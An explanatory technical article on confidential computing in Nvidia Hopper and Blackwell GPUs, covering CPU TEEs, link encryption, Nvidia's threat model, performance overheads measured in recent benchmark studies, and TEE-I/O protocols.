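# Confidential computing and TEE-I/O on Nvidia Blackwell GPUs

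## What confidential computing protects, and how it reached GPUs

Confidential computing lets a customer run a program on someone else's computer so that the computer's owner can't read the data or alter the program. The processor encrypts the memory the program uses and signs a report of its identity and settings, which the customer can check remotely. Intel and AMD built this protection into server CPUs before Nvidia added it to its data-center GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic when an AI model trains or answers a question. Nvidia's Hopper generation got a confidential mode in 2023, and its Blackwell generation, announced in March 2024, has a revised mode that also encrypts the traffic between GPUs.

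Confidential computing protects data while it is being processed. Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and on the network, but an ordinary processor computes only on plaintext, so the data has to be unencrypted in memory during processing. On a rented server, that memory belongs to somebody else. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists what this exposes when a language model runs there: the prompt, the generated text, the KV cache (intermediate results the model stores for the conversation so far) and the model weights. The host operating system can read all of it, as can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and anyone with physical access and the right equipment. This may therefore harm both the customer who supplies the data and the company that supplies the model.

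### The trusted execution environment

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based attested Trusted Execution Environment". *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adopts this definition for Nvidia's products. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or change. Attestation matters as much as isolation because, without a signed report from the hardware, the customer would have only the operator's word that the protection was on.

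Intel's earlier technology, SGX, protected selected parts of an application, which the developer had to separate from the rest. The newer designs protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software can run in it mostly unchanged. Such a machine is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Nvidia's confidential mode requires the GPU to be attached to a CVM on a CPU that supports Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP.

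*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how Intel's version works. The hypervisor still decides which memory and how much processor time a virtual machine gets, but it loses control over the memory's contents. The TDX Module, Intel-signed software that runs in a special processor mode, takes over managing the CVM's private memory. The processor encrypts the CVM's private data in 64-byte pieces before sending it to main memory, using a key that it generated for that one virtual machine and never reveals to software. A hypervisor that tries to read such a piece gets zeros.

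AMD added similar protections in stages. Its first generation, SEV, encrypted only memory. SEV-ES also encrypted the contents of the processor's registers. SEV-SNP then added protection against a hypervisor that corrupts, replays or remaps the encrypted pages, using a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) compares the two companies' designs and explains that Intel puts one privileged software module in charge, while AMD divides the work among several hardware mechanisms and a separate security processor, which manages the keys.

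### Why a GPU has to join

Devices such as disks and network cards stay outside the CVM, but this poses little risk because they can store or send data without decrypting it. The CVM encrypts its data and copies the ciphertext into memory it shares with the host, where the device can read it.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out that a GPU is a computer in its own right, and that the code and data it works on must end up as plaintext in its own memory. If the GPU stays outside the TEE, the operator can read the model weights there, and encryption on the CPU side achieves very little. Bringing the GPU inside is awkward because the CPU hardware that keeps intruders out of the CVM's memory also keeps out the GPU. Current systems work around this by passing encrypted data through a shared staging area called the bounce buffer.

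Researchers had tried to solve the problem before Nvidia did. Gu and colleagues write that Graviton, a 2018 design, required changes to the GPU's command processor, which its inventors could test only in emulation because Nvidia's hardware is closed. HIX, from 2019, changed the connection between CPU and GPU instead, but left both that connection and the GPU's memory open to hardware attacks. Other groups tried software alone, but only the manufacturer could put the protection into the chip and its firmware.

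Which parts of the system Nvidia had to protect depends on where data is stored and how it moves. Large AI models are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted in the same package as the GPU. On Blackwell, HBM delivers about 8 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia. The link to the CPU, PCI Express (PCIe), is much slower. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports a measured rate of 55.7 gigabytes per second from CPU to GPU on a Blackwell B300 with confidential mode off. GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, which models too large for one GPU use constantly. NVLink carries up to 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU.

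Commands cross PCIe as well as data. The CPU tells the GPU to run one function after another, and each such command is called a kernel launch ("kernel" here means a GPU function, not an operating system kernel). One step of a model's work can take hundreds or thousands of launches. When a language model answers a prompt, it first reads the whole prompt at once, in a burst of arithmetic called prefill. It then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is called decode. Decode involves a small exchange with the CPU at every token. Because the GPU computes on plaintext at full speed even in confidential mode, almost all of the slowdown comes from crossing PCIe, and a workload that crosses often and computes little between crossings slows down the most.

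Data in HBM is not encrypted, although Asad and Grunseid write as if it were. When Nvidia introduced the feature on its Hopper H100 chip, it said that it does not encrypt HBM and that it considers memory inside the package safe from everyday physical attack tools. A hardware firewall keeps the host out of HBM. The GPU's firmware sets up this firewall at boot, before it enables the PCIe link.

### How the links are encrypted: AES-GCM

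According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key encrypts the traffic in and out of the GPU. This cipher provides authenticated encryption, which hides a message and reveals any change to it.

Both ends hold the same secret key. AES by itself takes a 16-byte block and scrambles it in a way that only a holder of the key can reproduce. GCM does not put the message through AES directly. It takes a number called the initialization vector (IV), attaches a block counter *i*, scrambles the pair, and combines the result with the message by exclusive-or, an operation that flips a bit of the message wherever the other input has a 1:

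*Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(IV ‖ i)*

Here *P* is the plaintext, *C* the ciphertext and *K* the key. The receiver generates the same scrambled blocks and applies them again to restore the plaintext.

The IV has to change with every message. If two messages used the same key and IV, an eavesdropper could XOR the ciphertexts to cancel the keystream, leaving *P ⊕ P′*, the bitwise difference between the two plaintexts. Identical messages would also produce identical ciphertexts. Nvidia uses a 96-bit IV that advances with each message, and its software automatically replaces the key long before the roughly 2⁹⁶ possible values run out.

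An attacker can still alter an encrypted message, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. So the sender also computes an authentication tag, a short value that depends on the key, the IV and the whole ciphertext. The receiver computes its own version and rejects the message if the two differ. Nertney and Mandakolathur call the tag a digital signature, which is slightly imprecise. Either holder of the key can produce a valid tag, so it can prove a message's authenticity only to the two ends of the link. To prove something to an outsider, a GPU needs a private key that it shares with no one.

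An attacker can also record a valid message and resend it unchanged, hoping the receiver will act on it twice. A counter defeats this replay attack. Both ends count the messages, and the receiver decrypts each one with the IV set by its own count, regardless of the IV the message carries. If the attacker replays message 41 when the receiver expects message 57, the tags will not match. Dropping or reordering messages also causes a mismatch.

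The CPU's main memory lacks some of these protections. TDX encrypts it with AES in a different mode, XTS, whose output varies with the memory address but not with time, so the same value written twice to the same address produces the same ciphertext. TDX can attach an integrity code to each piece of memory, but it has no counter that the processor could use to check whether that piece is the latest version. Cheng and colleagues therefore report that TDX does not defend against an attacker with physical access who replaces a region of memory with an old copy.

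### Nvidia's threat model

A threat model states which attackers a system must withstand. In the August 2025 edition of the white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur put these in scope:

- software attacks, including those by the host's own administrator
- "basic physical attacks", such as a probe on the PCIe connection
- software rollback, where the attacker reinstalls old firmware with known holes
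- attacks on the cryptography
- rollback and replay of data

Confidential computing threat models exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. The second exclusion is hard to avoid because the data center's owner can always cut the power. Doing so interrupts the customer's service but doesn't expose their secrets, because the keys are lost when the GPU resets or the CVM shuts down.

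The threat model also covers attacks through management and debugging interfaces. Servers contain a small management computer with its own network connection, which technicians can use to reach nearly everything in the machine. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks this computer from the customer's data and gives it only anonymous information about the card's health. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and the performance counters from which an observer might infer what a program is doing. In their independent account of the same threat model, Gu and colleagues assume the attacker can also install different firmware on the GPU, move the GPU from one CVM to another, or physically remove it from the server. They exclude attacks that involve opening the chip package to probe the HBM or internal wiring, which has a good chance of destroying the chip.

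It is not very clear which physical attacks count as "basic" when they fall between probing a PCIe slot and removing a chip's lid. Nertney and Mandakolathur list goals that include keeping an attacker from extracting a customer's code or data with an interposer, a device fitted between a chip and its memory or bus to observe or change the traffic. They include interposers on both the PCIe link and the bus to DDR, the CPU's main memory. Nvidia controls one end of the PCIe link and can encrypt it as it likes, but it does not control the CPU's memory. AMD controls that memory on its own processors. However, Singh, presenting SEV-SNP for AMD, listed attacks on data buses in a running system among the things it does not protect against, so a customer who read only Nvidia's goals would expect more protection than AMD promises.

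The mismatch matters because the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's. The CVM holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU, and it has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into the CVM has in effect broken the GPU's protection as well.

Customers must also trust the manufacturers, which differ in how much they disclose. Intel publishes the source code of the TDX Module, although customers still have to trust that the signed version matches it. Nvidia has open-sourced its kernel driver and some attestation tools, but most of the components that enforce confidential mode remain closed. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the design from patents, talks and intercepted traffic between the driver and the chip. Public sources contradict each other about what some parts of the GPU do.

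### From Hopper to Blackwell

Nvidia first built a partial version of confidential computing on its Ampere generation. It kept data secret but could not protect the code or detect tampering. The H100, the first Hopper chip, was the first GPU with full support. Nvidia opened the feature to early users in July 2023 and made it generally available in February 2024, initially only for a CVM with a single GPU. A later mode gave all eight GPUs in a server to one CVM but left the NVLink traffic between them in plaintext.

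Blackwell encrypts that traffic too, for up to eight GPUs. Nvidia offers confidential mode on the RTX PRO 6000 and on the HGX B200 and B300 boards, which are used in eight-GPU servers. Nvidia says the next generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs.

| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| CPU main memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| PCIe link | Encrypted | Encrypted |
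| GPU memory (HBM) | Plaintext, closed to the host | Plaintext, closed to the host |
| NVLink between GPUs | Plaintext | Encrypted |

Speed was the other selling point. At the launch, Nvidia (2024) presented "Secure AI" as one of Blackwell's six main technologies and promised protection "without compromising performance". In its description of the architecture, Nvidia calls Blackwell "the first TEE-I/O capable GPU in the industry" and claims "nearly identical throughput performance compared to unencrypted modes". TEE-I/O lets a device read and write a CVM's memory directly over a hardware-encrypted link, so the bounce buffer is no longer needed.

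To use TEE-I/O, a capable GPU also needs a CPU, firmware and drivers that support it, and Nvidia's own text pairs the GPU with "TEE-I/O capable hosts". Seventeen months after the launch, the white paper still described direct encrypted access on the B100 and B200 as a future feature. In June 2026, Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil sells access to AI models running in TEEs, were still waiting for Linux support. They had also looked for the measurements behind the claim of "nearly identical throughput" in Nvidia's Blackwell technical brief, but found none.

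In 2026, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reported that one large language model on a B300 system lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of its throughput in confidential mode, depending on how many requests it handled at once and how long they were. The tests used an inference program modified specifically for confidential mode, so the results are weak evidence of how much throughput a customer would lose by only switching the mode on.

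## How a CPU and a Blackwell GPU exchange data today

The server's operator turns on confidential mode, even though confidential computing treats the operator as a possible attacker. The operator writes the setting to a small memory chip attached to the GPU, either from the host or through the server's management computer, and then resets the GPU, which can't change modes while it is running. Letting the operator control this setting is safe because the GPU's signed report includes the mode, so a customer can refuse to use a GPU that the operator set up wrongly.

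Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, laid out the whole session for the H100, and Nertney and Mandakolathur give much the same steps for Hopper and Blackwell together:

1. The operator selects confidential mode and resets the GPU.
2. The GPU's firmware erases whatever earlier use left in memory.
3. The firmware raises the firewall around the GPU's memory, then opens the PCIe link.
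4. Nvidia's driver, running inside the CVM, agrees encryption keys with the GPU.
5. The customer's software requests the signed report and checks it.
6. The driver starts accepting programs.
7. When the CVM shuts down, the GPU locks until its next reset.

A third setting, devtools, lets developers measure their programs' performance. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list the protections as off, with the driver using the same paths as in confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur instead write that encryption stays on and only the performance counters become accessible. Attestation fails in this setting, and customers should treat devtools as unprotected whichever account is right.

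### Boot and keys

In a secure boot, each piece of firmware checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece before running it. Gu and colleagues reconstructed this chain for the H100. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Boot code fixed in the chip checks the FSP's firmware, and on some boards a separate security controller checks it too. The FSP then checks the initial code of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU. That code checks and starts the GSP's main firmware. The GSP then starts SEC2, a security processor designed for confidential mode.

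The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, which puts it in unprotected host memory for the GPU to read. The operator can tamper with it there, but the GPU won't run the altered firmware because the signature no longer matches.

It is unclear which processor sets up confidential mode and handles attestation, particularly on Blackwell. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia said in its talk that the FSP does both, but its patents assign these jobs to SEC2. They also found driver code suggesting that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. They think Nvidia is moving security functions between the FSP and SEC2. Both are inside the trusted boundary, so the customer's security doesn't depend on which one performs these functions.

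Once the GSP is running, the driver opens a session with it using SPDM, an industry protocol by which a device proves its identity, reports measurements and agrees session keys. The two ends start without a shared secret, and the host can read everything they send each other. They solve this with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *gᵃ*, where *g* is a public value. The GPU picks *b* and sends *gᵇ*. Each side then raises what it received to its own secret power:

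*(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ*

Both now hold *gᵃᵇ*. They do the arithmetic in a mathematical group where nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover *a* from *gᵃ*, so the host can't work out the shared value from the messages it saw. The host could still try to impersonate the GPU, so the GPU must also prove its identity.

Both sides derive all their working keys from this one secret. On the H100, Gu and colleagues counted six keys for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, the units that move data in and out of the GPU. Each of the eight logical copy engines has four keys, one for each direction at each of two software privilege levels.

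The driver still rejects programs until a "ready" flag is set. According to NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580 (2025), the attestation software can set the flag, or the user can set it by hand. The flag is therefore a reminder to check the attestation report, and a careless customer can skip the check.

### Inside the GPU

Confidential mode divides the GPU's memory into two parts. Most of it becomes the compute protected region, which stores programs, model weights and intermediate results as plaintext. The GPU uses the small remainder for things like encrypted command buffers. The division takes up little memory. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reserved a fixed 700 MB on a B200 with 183 GB of usable memory.

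Different parts of the GPU have different rights to cross this boundary:

| Part | What it does | Access across the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Compute units | Run the customer's programs | None; an attempt causes a memory fault |
| Copy engines | Move data in and out | Yes, encrypting on the way out and decrypting on the way in |
| GSP | Manages the GPU and takes commands from the kernel driver | Yes, with its own encryption hardware |
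| SEC2 | Checks signed commands, wipes freed memory | Can decrypt what comes in but cannot encrypt |

The rule for the compute units matters most. Without it, a faulty or malicious GPU program could copy the model weights to unprotected memory, where the host could read them.

The contents of HBM are not encrypted, so only the firewall keeps the host from reading them. HBM consists of separate dies (individual pieces of silicon) next to the GPU's own, so the real boundary is the package that holds them all, although Verma and Drean write that everything leaving the die must be encrypted. According to the driver 580 notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the package, encrypts the traffic to those chips.

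The host normally controls a GPU through its registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status. PCIe exposes them to the host as a 16 MB window. To imitate an attacker, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the entire window on an H100 four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations still returned a nonzero value. The host needs a few registers to manage the card, but Nvidia hasn't published what these 1,042 locations contain.

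Disabling the debugging port and performance counters protects the customer from the operator, but it also makes it harder for the customer to find out why a program is slow. Asad and Grunseid report that in confidential mode, Nvidia's profiler turns off its GPU tracing, and the standard function for timing GPU work in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for GPUs, can return negative durations. They say the timing restriction is a deliberate defense against attackers who infer secrets from timing. Nvidia lists the function in its notes among those it "might" enable in a future release.

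### Driver versions and test machines

With driver 580, released in August 2025, Nvidia declared confidential mode on the B200 ready for general use, but only with one GPU per CVM and a bounce buffer. The driver did not yet support the eight-GPU CVMs that the white paper of the same month describes, so programs that needed several GPUs to work together couldn't run in confidential mode. Nvidia called the limit temporary, and by 2026 Asad and Grunseid could give all eight B200s in a server to one CVM.

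On Blackwell, driver 580 also lacked key rotation, the automatic replacement of session keys that the white paper describes. Nvidia's notes list IV exhaustion as a known issue in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, where it crashes the application, even though a GPU sending a million messages a second would need more than 10¹⁵ years to use up the roughly 2⁹⁶ IVs available per key.

The number of usable IVs must therefore be much smaller. Gu and colleagues found that several channels on one copy engine share a key, while each channel keeps its own IVs. An IV must not repeat under one key, so part of the 96 bits presumably identifies the channel and only the rest counts messages. Key rotation also limits how much ciphertext an eavesdropper can collect under one key. Hopper's eight-GPU mode lacks rotation too, and Nvidia tells users to restart the CVM if they want new keys.

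The best measurements of the CPU–GPU path on Blackwell come from two companies. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, used a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each test with confidential mode on and off, using the same disks and GPUs, and started each measured run from a clean boot. They began using clean boots after an early run showed a 16% slowdown when the true figure was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state.

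Verma and Drean, of Tinfoil, used a server with eight B300s and another with eight H200s, which are Hopper chips. They ran their main tests in virtual machines with 128 virtual processors, and generally ran inference tests once per setting. Both studies used Intel TDX and driver 595.71.05, which NVIDIA (2026) dates to April 28, 2026. In both, turning off confidential mode also turned off TDX, so the differences between the two modes include the overhead of protecting the CPU side.

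### One block of data, there and back

Suppose a program in the CVM wants to send a block of model weights to the GPU. The block is in the CVM's private memory, encrypted under a key that only the CPU has. The transfer goes as follows:

1. The CPU reads the block, which decrypts it inside the processor.
2. Nvidia's software encrypts it again with AES-GCM, using the session key for that copy engine and direction.
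3. The software writes the ciphertext and its authentication tag to the bounce buffer, in memory that the host can also read.
4. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
5. The engine checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes it to the protected region.

When data returns to the CPU, the GPU's copy engine encrypts it and writes it to the bounce buffer, and software on the CPU decrypts it into private memory. The CPU software uses special AES instructions but is still slower than the GPU's dedicated encryption hardware.

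The two studies differ on whether GPU traffic uses SWIOTLB, Linux's general bounce buffer for devices that can't reach a program's memory directly. Verma and Drean give SWIOTLB as an example of the staging area that GPU traffic uses. Asad and Grunseid watched the point in the kernel where SWIOTLB records its activity, and saw disk and network traffic but never traffic to the GPU.

They also put a probe on the decryption function in OpenSSL, the encryption library that Nvidia's software uses, while the GPU sent 8.25 GiB to the CPU. The probe recorded 17,505 calls that decrypted 8.44 GiB, or about 517 KB per call, which matched the size of the driver's own buffers. This is fairly convincing evidence that the driver manages its own bounce buffer, especially since Verma and Drean used the same driver version and don't report testing this. Enlarging the Linux buffer therefore probably won't speed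 up a GPU transfer. The host can read only ciphertext whichever buffer is used.

Asad and Grunseid then measured transfers of different sizes on one B200 in confidential mode. The last column follows from the first two:

| Transfer size | Rate | Time per transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | about 31 µs |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | about 35 µs |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | about 53 µs |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | about 145 µs |
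| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | about 7,000 µs |

These times roughly fit a fixed charge plus a charge per byte, where *n* is the number of bytes:

*t(n) ≈ 31 µs + 0.1 ns × n*

For large transfers the second term dominates and the rate approaches 10 GB/s. Encryption accounts for most of the transfer time. One core of the test machine could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s, and the driver used only about one core per GPU. Using four threads instead of one left the rate to the GPU at 10.2 GB/s, and using sixteen reduced it to 5.4 GB/s.

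For small transfers, most of the time is fixed overhead, which Asad and Grunseid attribute to setting up the cipher. Their numbers don't support this very well. They put the setup at 3 to 6 µs, but a 4 KB transfer takes about 31 µs, and the encryption library used less than 9% of the CPU time. Most of the delay must come from other parts of the path.

Verma and Drean found that transfer speed also depends on the type of memory. Programmers usually "pin" the memory they want to send, locking it in place so that the GPU can fetch it directly. On the B300, pinned memory reached 55.7 GB/s with confidential mode off but only 4 to 11 GB/s with it on. Unpinned memory slowed only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s, so it was faster than pinned memory in confidential mode.

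Verma and Drean didn't know why pinned memory performed worse than ordinary memory, and guessed that Nvidia hadn't optimized it. In confidential mode on the H100, Nvidia's software treats pinned memory as memory that it has to move back and forth in encrypted pages. If Blackwell's software does the same, that could explain the difference. Pinning no longer serves its purpose in a CVM, because the GPU can't fetch directly from the CVM's private memory.

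These results also make the 10 GB/s limit look less certain. Verma and Drean measured 15.0 GB/s, more than one core could encrypt on the other test machine, so they must have used either a faster core or several cores. Asad and Grunseid report only 3.5 GB/s elsewhere in their paper, against 51.6 GB/s with the mode off, and don't explain the discrepancy. Filling a B200's 183 GB of memory would take about 4 seconds at 51.6 GB/s, 18 seconds at 10 GB/s and 52 seconds at 3.5 GB/s.

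That delay is tolerable if it happens once, when a model loads, but software can make it much worse. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports a 34-fold slowdown in model loading with unmodified software, far more than the drop in bandwidth alone would cause. Its remedies include a loader that uses a pool of CUDA contexts, which are the separate sessions that programs open on a GPU. Asad and Grunseid tested their threads within a single context, so the limit of one core may apply to each context rather than to the whole GPU.

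### One kernel launch

A kernel launch carries very little data. The copy engine has already put the kernel's code in the GPU's memory, so the command only needs the code's address, its arguments and instructions for dividing the work among the compute units. Normally, the CPU writes the command to a queue in host memory and signals the GPU, which reads the queue directly.

In confidential mode the GPU can't read a queue in the CVM's private memory, and the host could alter a plaintext queue in shared memory. The driver therefore encrypts the command and puts it in a staging buffer. The GPU fetches the command, checks it, decrypts it into the protected region and only then starts the kernel. When the kernel finishes, the GPU sends back an encrypted completion signal.

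Gu and colleagues could follow this process closely for memory-management commands because Nvidia publishes the source code of the driver that sends them. SEC2 first checks a set of signed commands that create 16 launch channels, whose queues are inside the protected region. Each channel then alternates between decrypting the next batch of commands and running it. A partner channel tracks the launch channel's progress and moves it to its next cycle.

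The software that launches ordinary CUDA kernels is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues had to infer that it works in a similar way. They saw it fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. They saw no sign of the launches in the kernel driver, the only software that talks to the GSP.

Asad and Grunseid nevertheless say that every launch passes through the GSP's encrypted command channel, and they blame this channel for the extra delay. Their evidence is a trace of system calls in which the commands to the GSP appeared as calls to the kernel driver. Since they studied a newer driver on a newer GPU, it is possible that Nvidia changed the route. It is also possible that they saw the GSP's management traffic and took it for the launches. The delay itself is much better established than its cause:

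| Operation | Mode off | Mode on | Added time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | about 12 µs | 4.6 |
| Launch, B300 (Verma and Drean) | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | about 19 µs | 3.5 |
| Launch and wait for the result, B300 (Verma and Drean) | 14 µs | 55 µs | 41 µs | 3.9 |

With confidential mode on, a launch on Asad and Grunseid's machine took about 4.6 times as long as with it off. They label this result "3.5×" because they divide the added time by the original time, so the two studies don't agree as exactly as their figures suggest. Launch times on the two machines also differed by a factor of two with confidential mode off, so small differences between the studies probably don't mean much.

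Asad and Grunseid found that a synchronization on its own, in which the CPU checks whether the GPU has finished, took almost no extra time (1.67 µs instead of 1.62 µs). This is consistent with the last row of the table because Verma and Drean made the CPU wait for each kernel to finish before launching the next, so every launch had to complete a full round trip.

Launches are slower when a CVM has several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 µs per launch with all eight B200s in one CVM and concluded that the overhead grows with the number of GPUs, but they give figures only for one GPU and for eight. Verma and Drean found that the big jump came between one GPU and two, and that the overhead in multi-GPU mode was about twice that of a single GPU. The extra overhead therefore seems to come from switching to multi-GPU mode rather than from each added GPU. Hopper showed no such jump, and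 a single launch there took only about twice as long in confidential mode.

Nobody outside Nvidia seems to know exactly where the time goes. Verma and Drean observed that the set-up before encryption took most of it and the encryption took little. This is plausible, since a launch command contains very little data to encrypt.

Programs can avoid most of the delay with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of launches that one command can replay. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a small program that imitated one decode step of a 36-layer language model, using about 181 launches. When the CPU sent each launch separately, confidential mode lengthened the step from 2,644 to 6,358 µs. When the whole step was recorded as a graph, confidential mode lengthened it only from 2,500 to 2,589 µs.

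The test also checks the paper's estimate of 12 µs per launch. The slow version took 3,714 µs longer in confidential mode, or about 20 µs for each of its 181 launches. The paper advises treating 12 µs as a minimum, and using it to predict the slowdown in this case would have given too low a figure.

### How a small read-back blocks the CPU

At the end of each decode step, the GPU sends the CPU the new token, which is only a few bytes. Programs normally request it with an asynchronous copy. The CPU queues the request and immediately goes back to preparing the next step, and the copy happens when the GPU is ready.

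In confidential mode, the copy engine can deliver the token only to the bounce buffer, in encrypted form. Software on the CPU must then decrypt it and move it to private memory. Verma and Drean explain that the function that was supposed to return immediately may now wait until all of this is done. The CPU therefore also waits for the GPU to finish the current step, since there is no token to decrypt until then. The CPU can prepare and launch the next step only after the function returns, so the GPU is idle between steps.

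If the GPU needs time *G* for a step and the CPU needs time *C* to prepare one, the two can normally overlap, and each step takes about as long as the slower of them. When the copy blocks, the times add up:

*max(G, C) becomes G + C*

The copy itself is a negligible part of this. Asad and Grunseid found that reading back the token took 5.3 µs in a small test loop. More generally, *The Serialized Bridge* says that asynchrony between the CPU and GPU "is silently revoked". The program still runs and gives correct results, so its developer may not notice the change.

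The solution is to let a separate CPU thread make the copy. That thread still has to wait, but the thread that schedules the GPU's work can continue. Nvidia's inference program, TensorRT-LLM, does this, and so does a modified version of SGLang, an open-source alternative. When Asad and Grunseid applied the change on a single GPU, the time per token fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as with confidential mode off. This is good evidence that the blocked scheduler, not the encryption, caused most of the slowdown in that test.

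### The end of a session

The GPU erases some data while the session is running. When a program frees memory, the driver sends SEC2 a signed command to overwrite that memory with zeros, and SEC2 checks the signature before running the command. The host can detect the erasure but can't change which memory SEC2 erases.

The rest has to wait until the CVM shuts down. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that the GPU accepts only one driver start per boot, so it locks as soon as the driver exits. Customers therefore have to keep the driver loaded even when no program is using the GPU, or the session will end early.

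To use the GPU again, the operator must reset it. The firmware then erases the memory, the internal state and all the session keys, whether or not the next session will be confidential. It also keeps the PCIe window to the GPU's memory closed until the erasure is complete, so an operator who resets the GPU in ordinary mode cannot read the previous session's data.

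## TEE-I/O: direct encrypted access without the bounce buffer

TEE-I/O removes the bounce buffer by letting the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory directly. Even the hypervisor can't read that memory, so the CVM must first check the device, and the CPU must then be able to distinguish that device's requests from other requests.

TEE-I/O relies on three industry protocols. SPDM identifies the device and sets up a secure channel to it. TDISP defines how a CVM checks the device, locks its configuration and admits it to the TEE. IDE encrypts the traffic in hardware at each end of the link. TDISP began as a separate specification in 2022 and, according to a Linux developers' message on LWN, is now a chapter of the PCI Express Base Specification, revision 7.0. Intel and AMD have their own CPU implementations, TDX Connect (Intel, 2025) and SEV-TIO (AMD, 2023).

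### Who takes part in TDISP

TDISP puts a security manager at each end of the link. On the CPU side, Intel uses the TDX Module and AMD uses its Secure Processor. The manager inside the device tracks the device's state and enforces the lock on its configuration. TDISP assigns interfaces to CVMs. An interface can be a whole device or a virtual slice of one, and it can belong to only one CVM at a time.

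The hypervisor carries messages between the two managers by copying them into and out of a mailbox on the device. SPDM encrypts and authenticates the session, so the hypervisor can't read or forge these messages, though it can still delay or drop them.

Under TDX Connect, the TDX Module rather than Nvidia's driver opens the SPDM session, and the hypervisor passes the device's certificates and measurements to the CVM. The hypervisor might alter them, so the TDX Module keeps a SHA-384 digest of the originals. The CVM computes its own digest of what it received, and the TDX Module checks that the two match.

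This check doesn't show that the measurements are recent, because the hypervisor may have collected them long before the CVM started. A CVM that needs recent measurements can send the device a random number to sign together with new measurements.

### From unlocked to running

On an Intel server, a device joins a CVM as follows:

1. The hypervisor finds that the device supports TDISP and asks the TDX Module to connect to it.
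2. The TDX Module opens an SPDM session and collects the device's certificates and signed measurements.
3. The TDX Module and the device set up IDE keys over this session.
4. When the CVM asks for the device, the hypervisor configures the interface and has the TDX Module lock it.
5. The device reports its locked configuration, including where its registers appear in memory.
6. The CVM checks the certificates, measurements and report.
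7. If they are acceptable, the CVM approves the memory mappings, which had been pending until then.
8. The TDX Module tells the device to start.

AMD's sequence is much the same. During it, the interface moves through these states:

| State | What the host can do | What the device can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Configure it freely | Use shared memory only |
| Locked | Change nothing that affects security | Nothing until the CVM accepts it |
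| Running | Change nothing that affects security | Read and write the CVM's private memory |
| Error | Unbind it from the CVM | Nothing that exposes the CVM's data |

The lock prevents the host from showing the CVM a safe configuration and changing it after the check. For example, the host normally sets where a device's registers appear in memory by writing to the device's base address registers. If it could move them after the check, the CVM might send commands or data to the wrong place. When the host tries this on a locked or running interface, the device enters the error state and loses access to the CVM's private memory.

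To recover, the hypervisor has to unbind the interface and bind it again, and the CVM has to repeat its checks. The device must erase any CVM data before it returns to the unlocked state. Intel lets each device maker decide how the CVM finds out about the error.

The hypervisor can also unbind a device at any time. This interrupts the customer's work, but neither company promises to prevent denial of service. When the CVM itself asks to disconnect a device, the hypervisor can ignore the request. If the CVM then reuses the memory, the device can still read whatever the CVM puts there. Intel therefore tells the CVM to confirm the state with the TDX Module before reusing the memory.

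Accepting a GPU also means trusting it with more of the CVM's memory. With a bounce buffer, the GPU can read only the data that the CVM's software sends it. Under TDX Connect, the GPU uses the same memory map as the CVM, and the first version of Intel's design (Intel, 2023) offered no finer control over what an accepted device could access. AMD lets the CVM supply page tables that could limit the device's access. A flaw in the GPU's firmware could therefore expose more memory under TEE-I/O than with a bounce buffer, especially with Intel's design.

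### What IDE does to each packet

PCIe sends data in packets. Each has a header, which contains information such as the destination address, and most also have a payload. IDE uses AES-GCM, the same cipher that Nvidia's software uses for the bounce buffer, but it treats the two parts differently:

*(C, tag) = AES-GCM_K(IV, H, P)*

Here *P* is the payload, *C* its encrypted form and *H* the header. The 96-bit tag covers the header and the payload, so the receiver detects a change to either. IDE also detects when an attacker replays, reorders or deletes packets.

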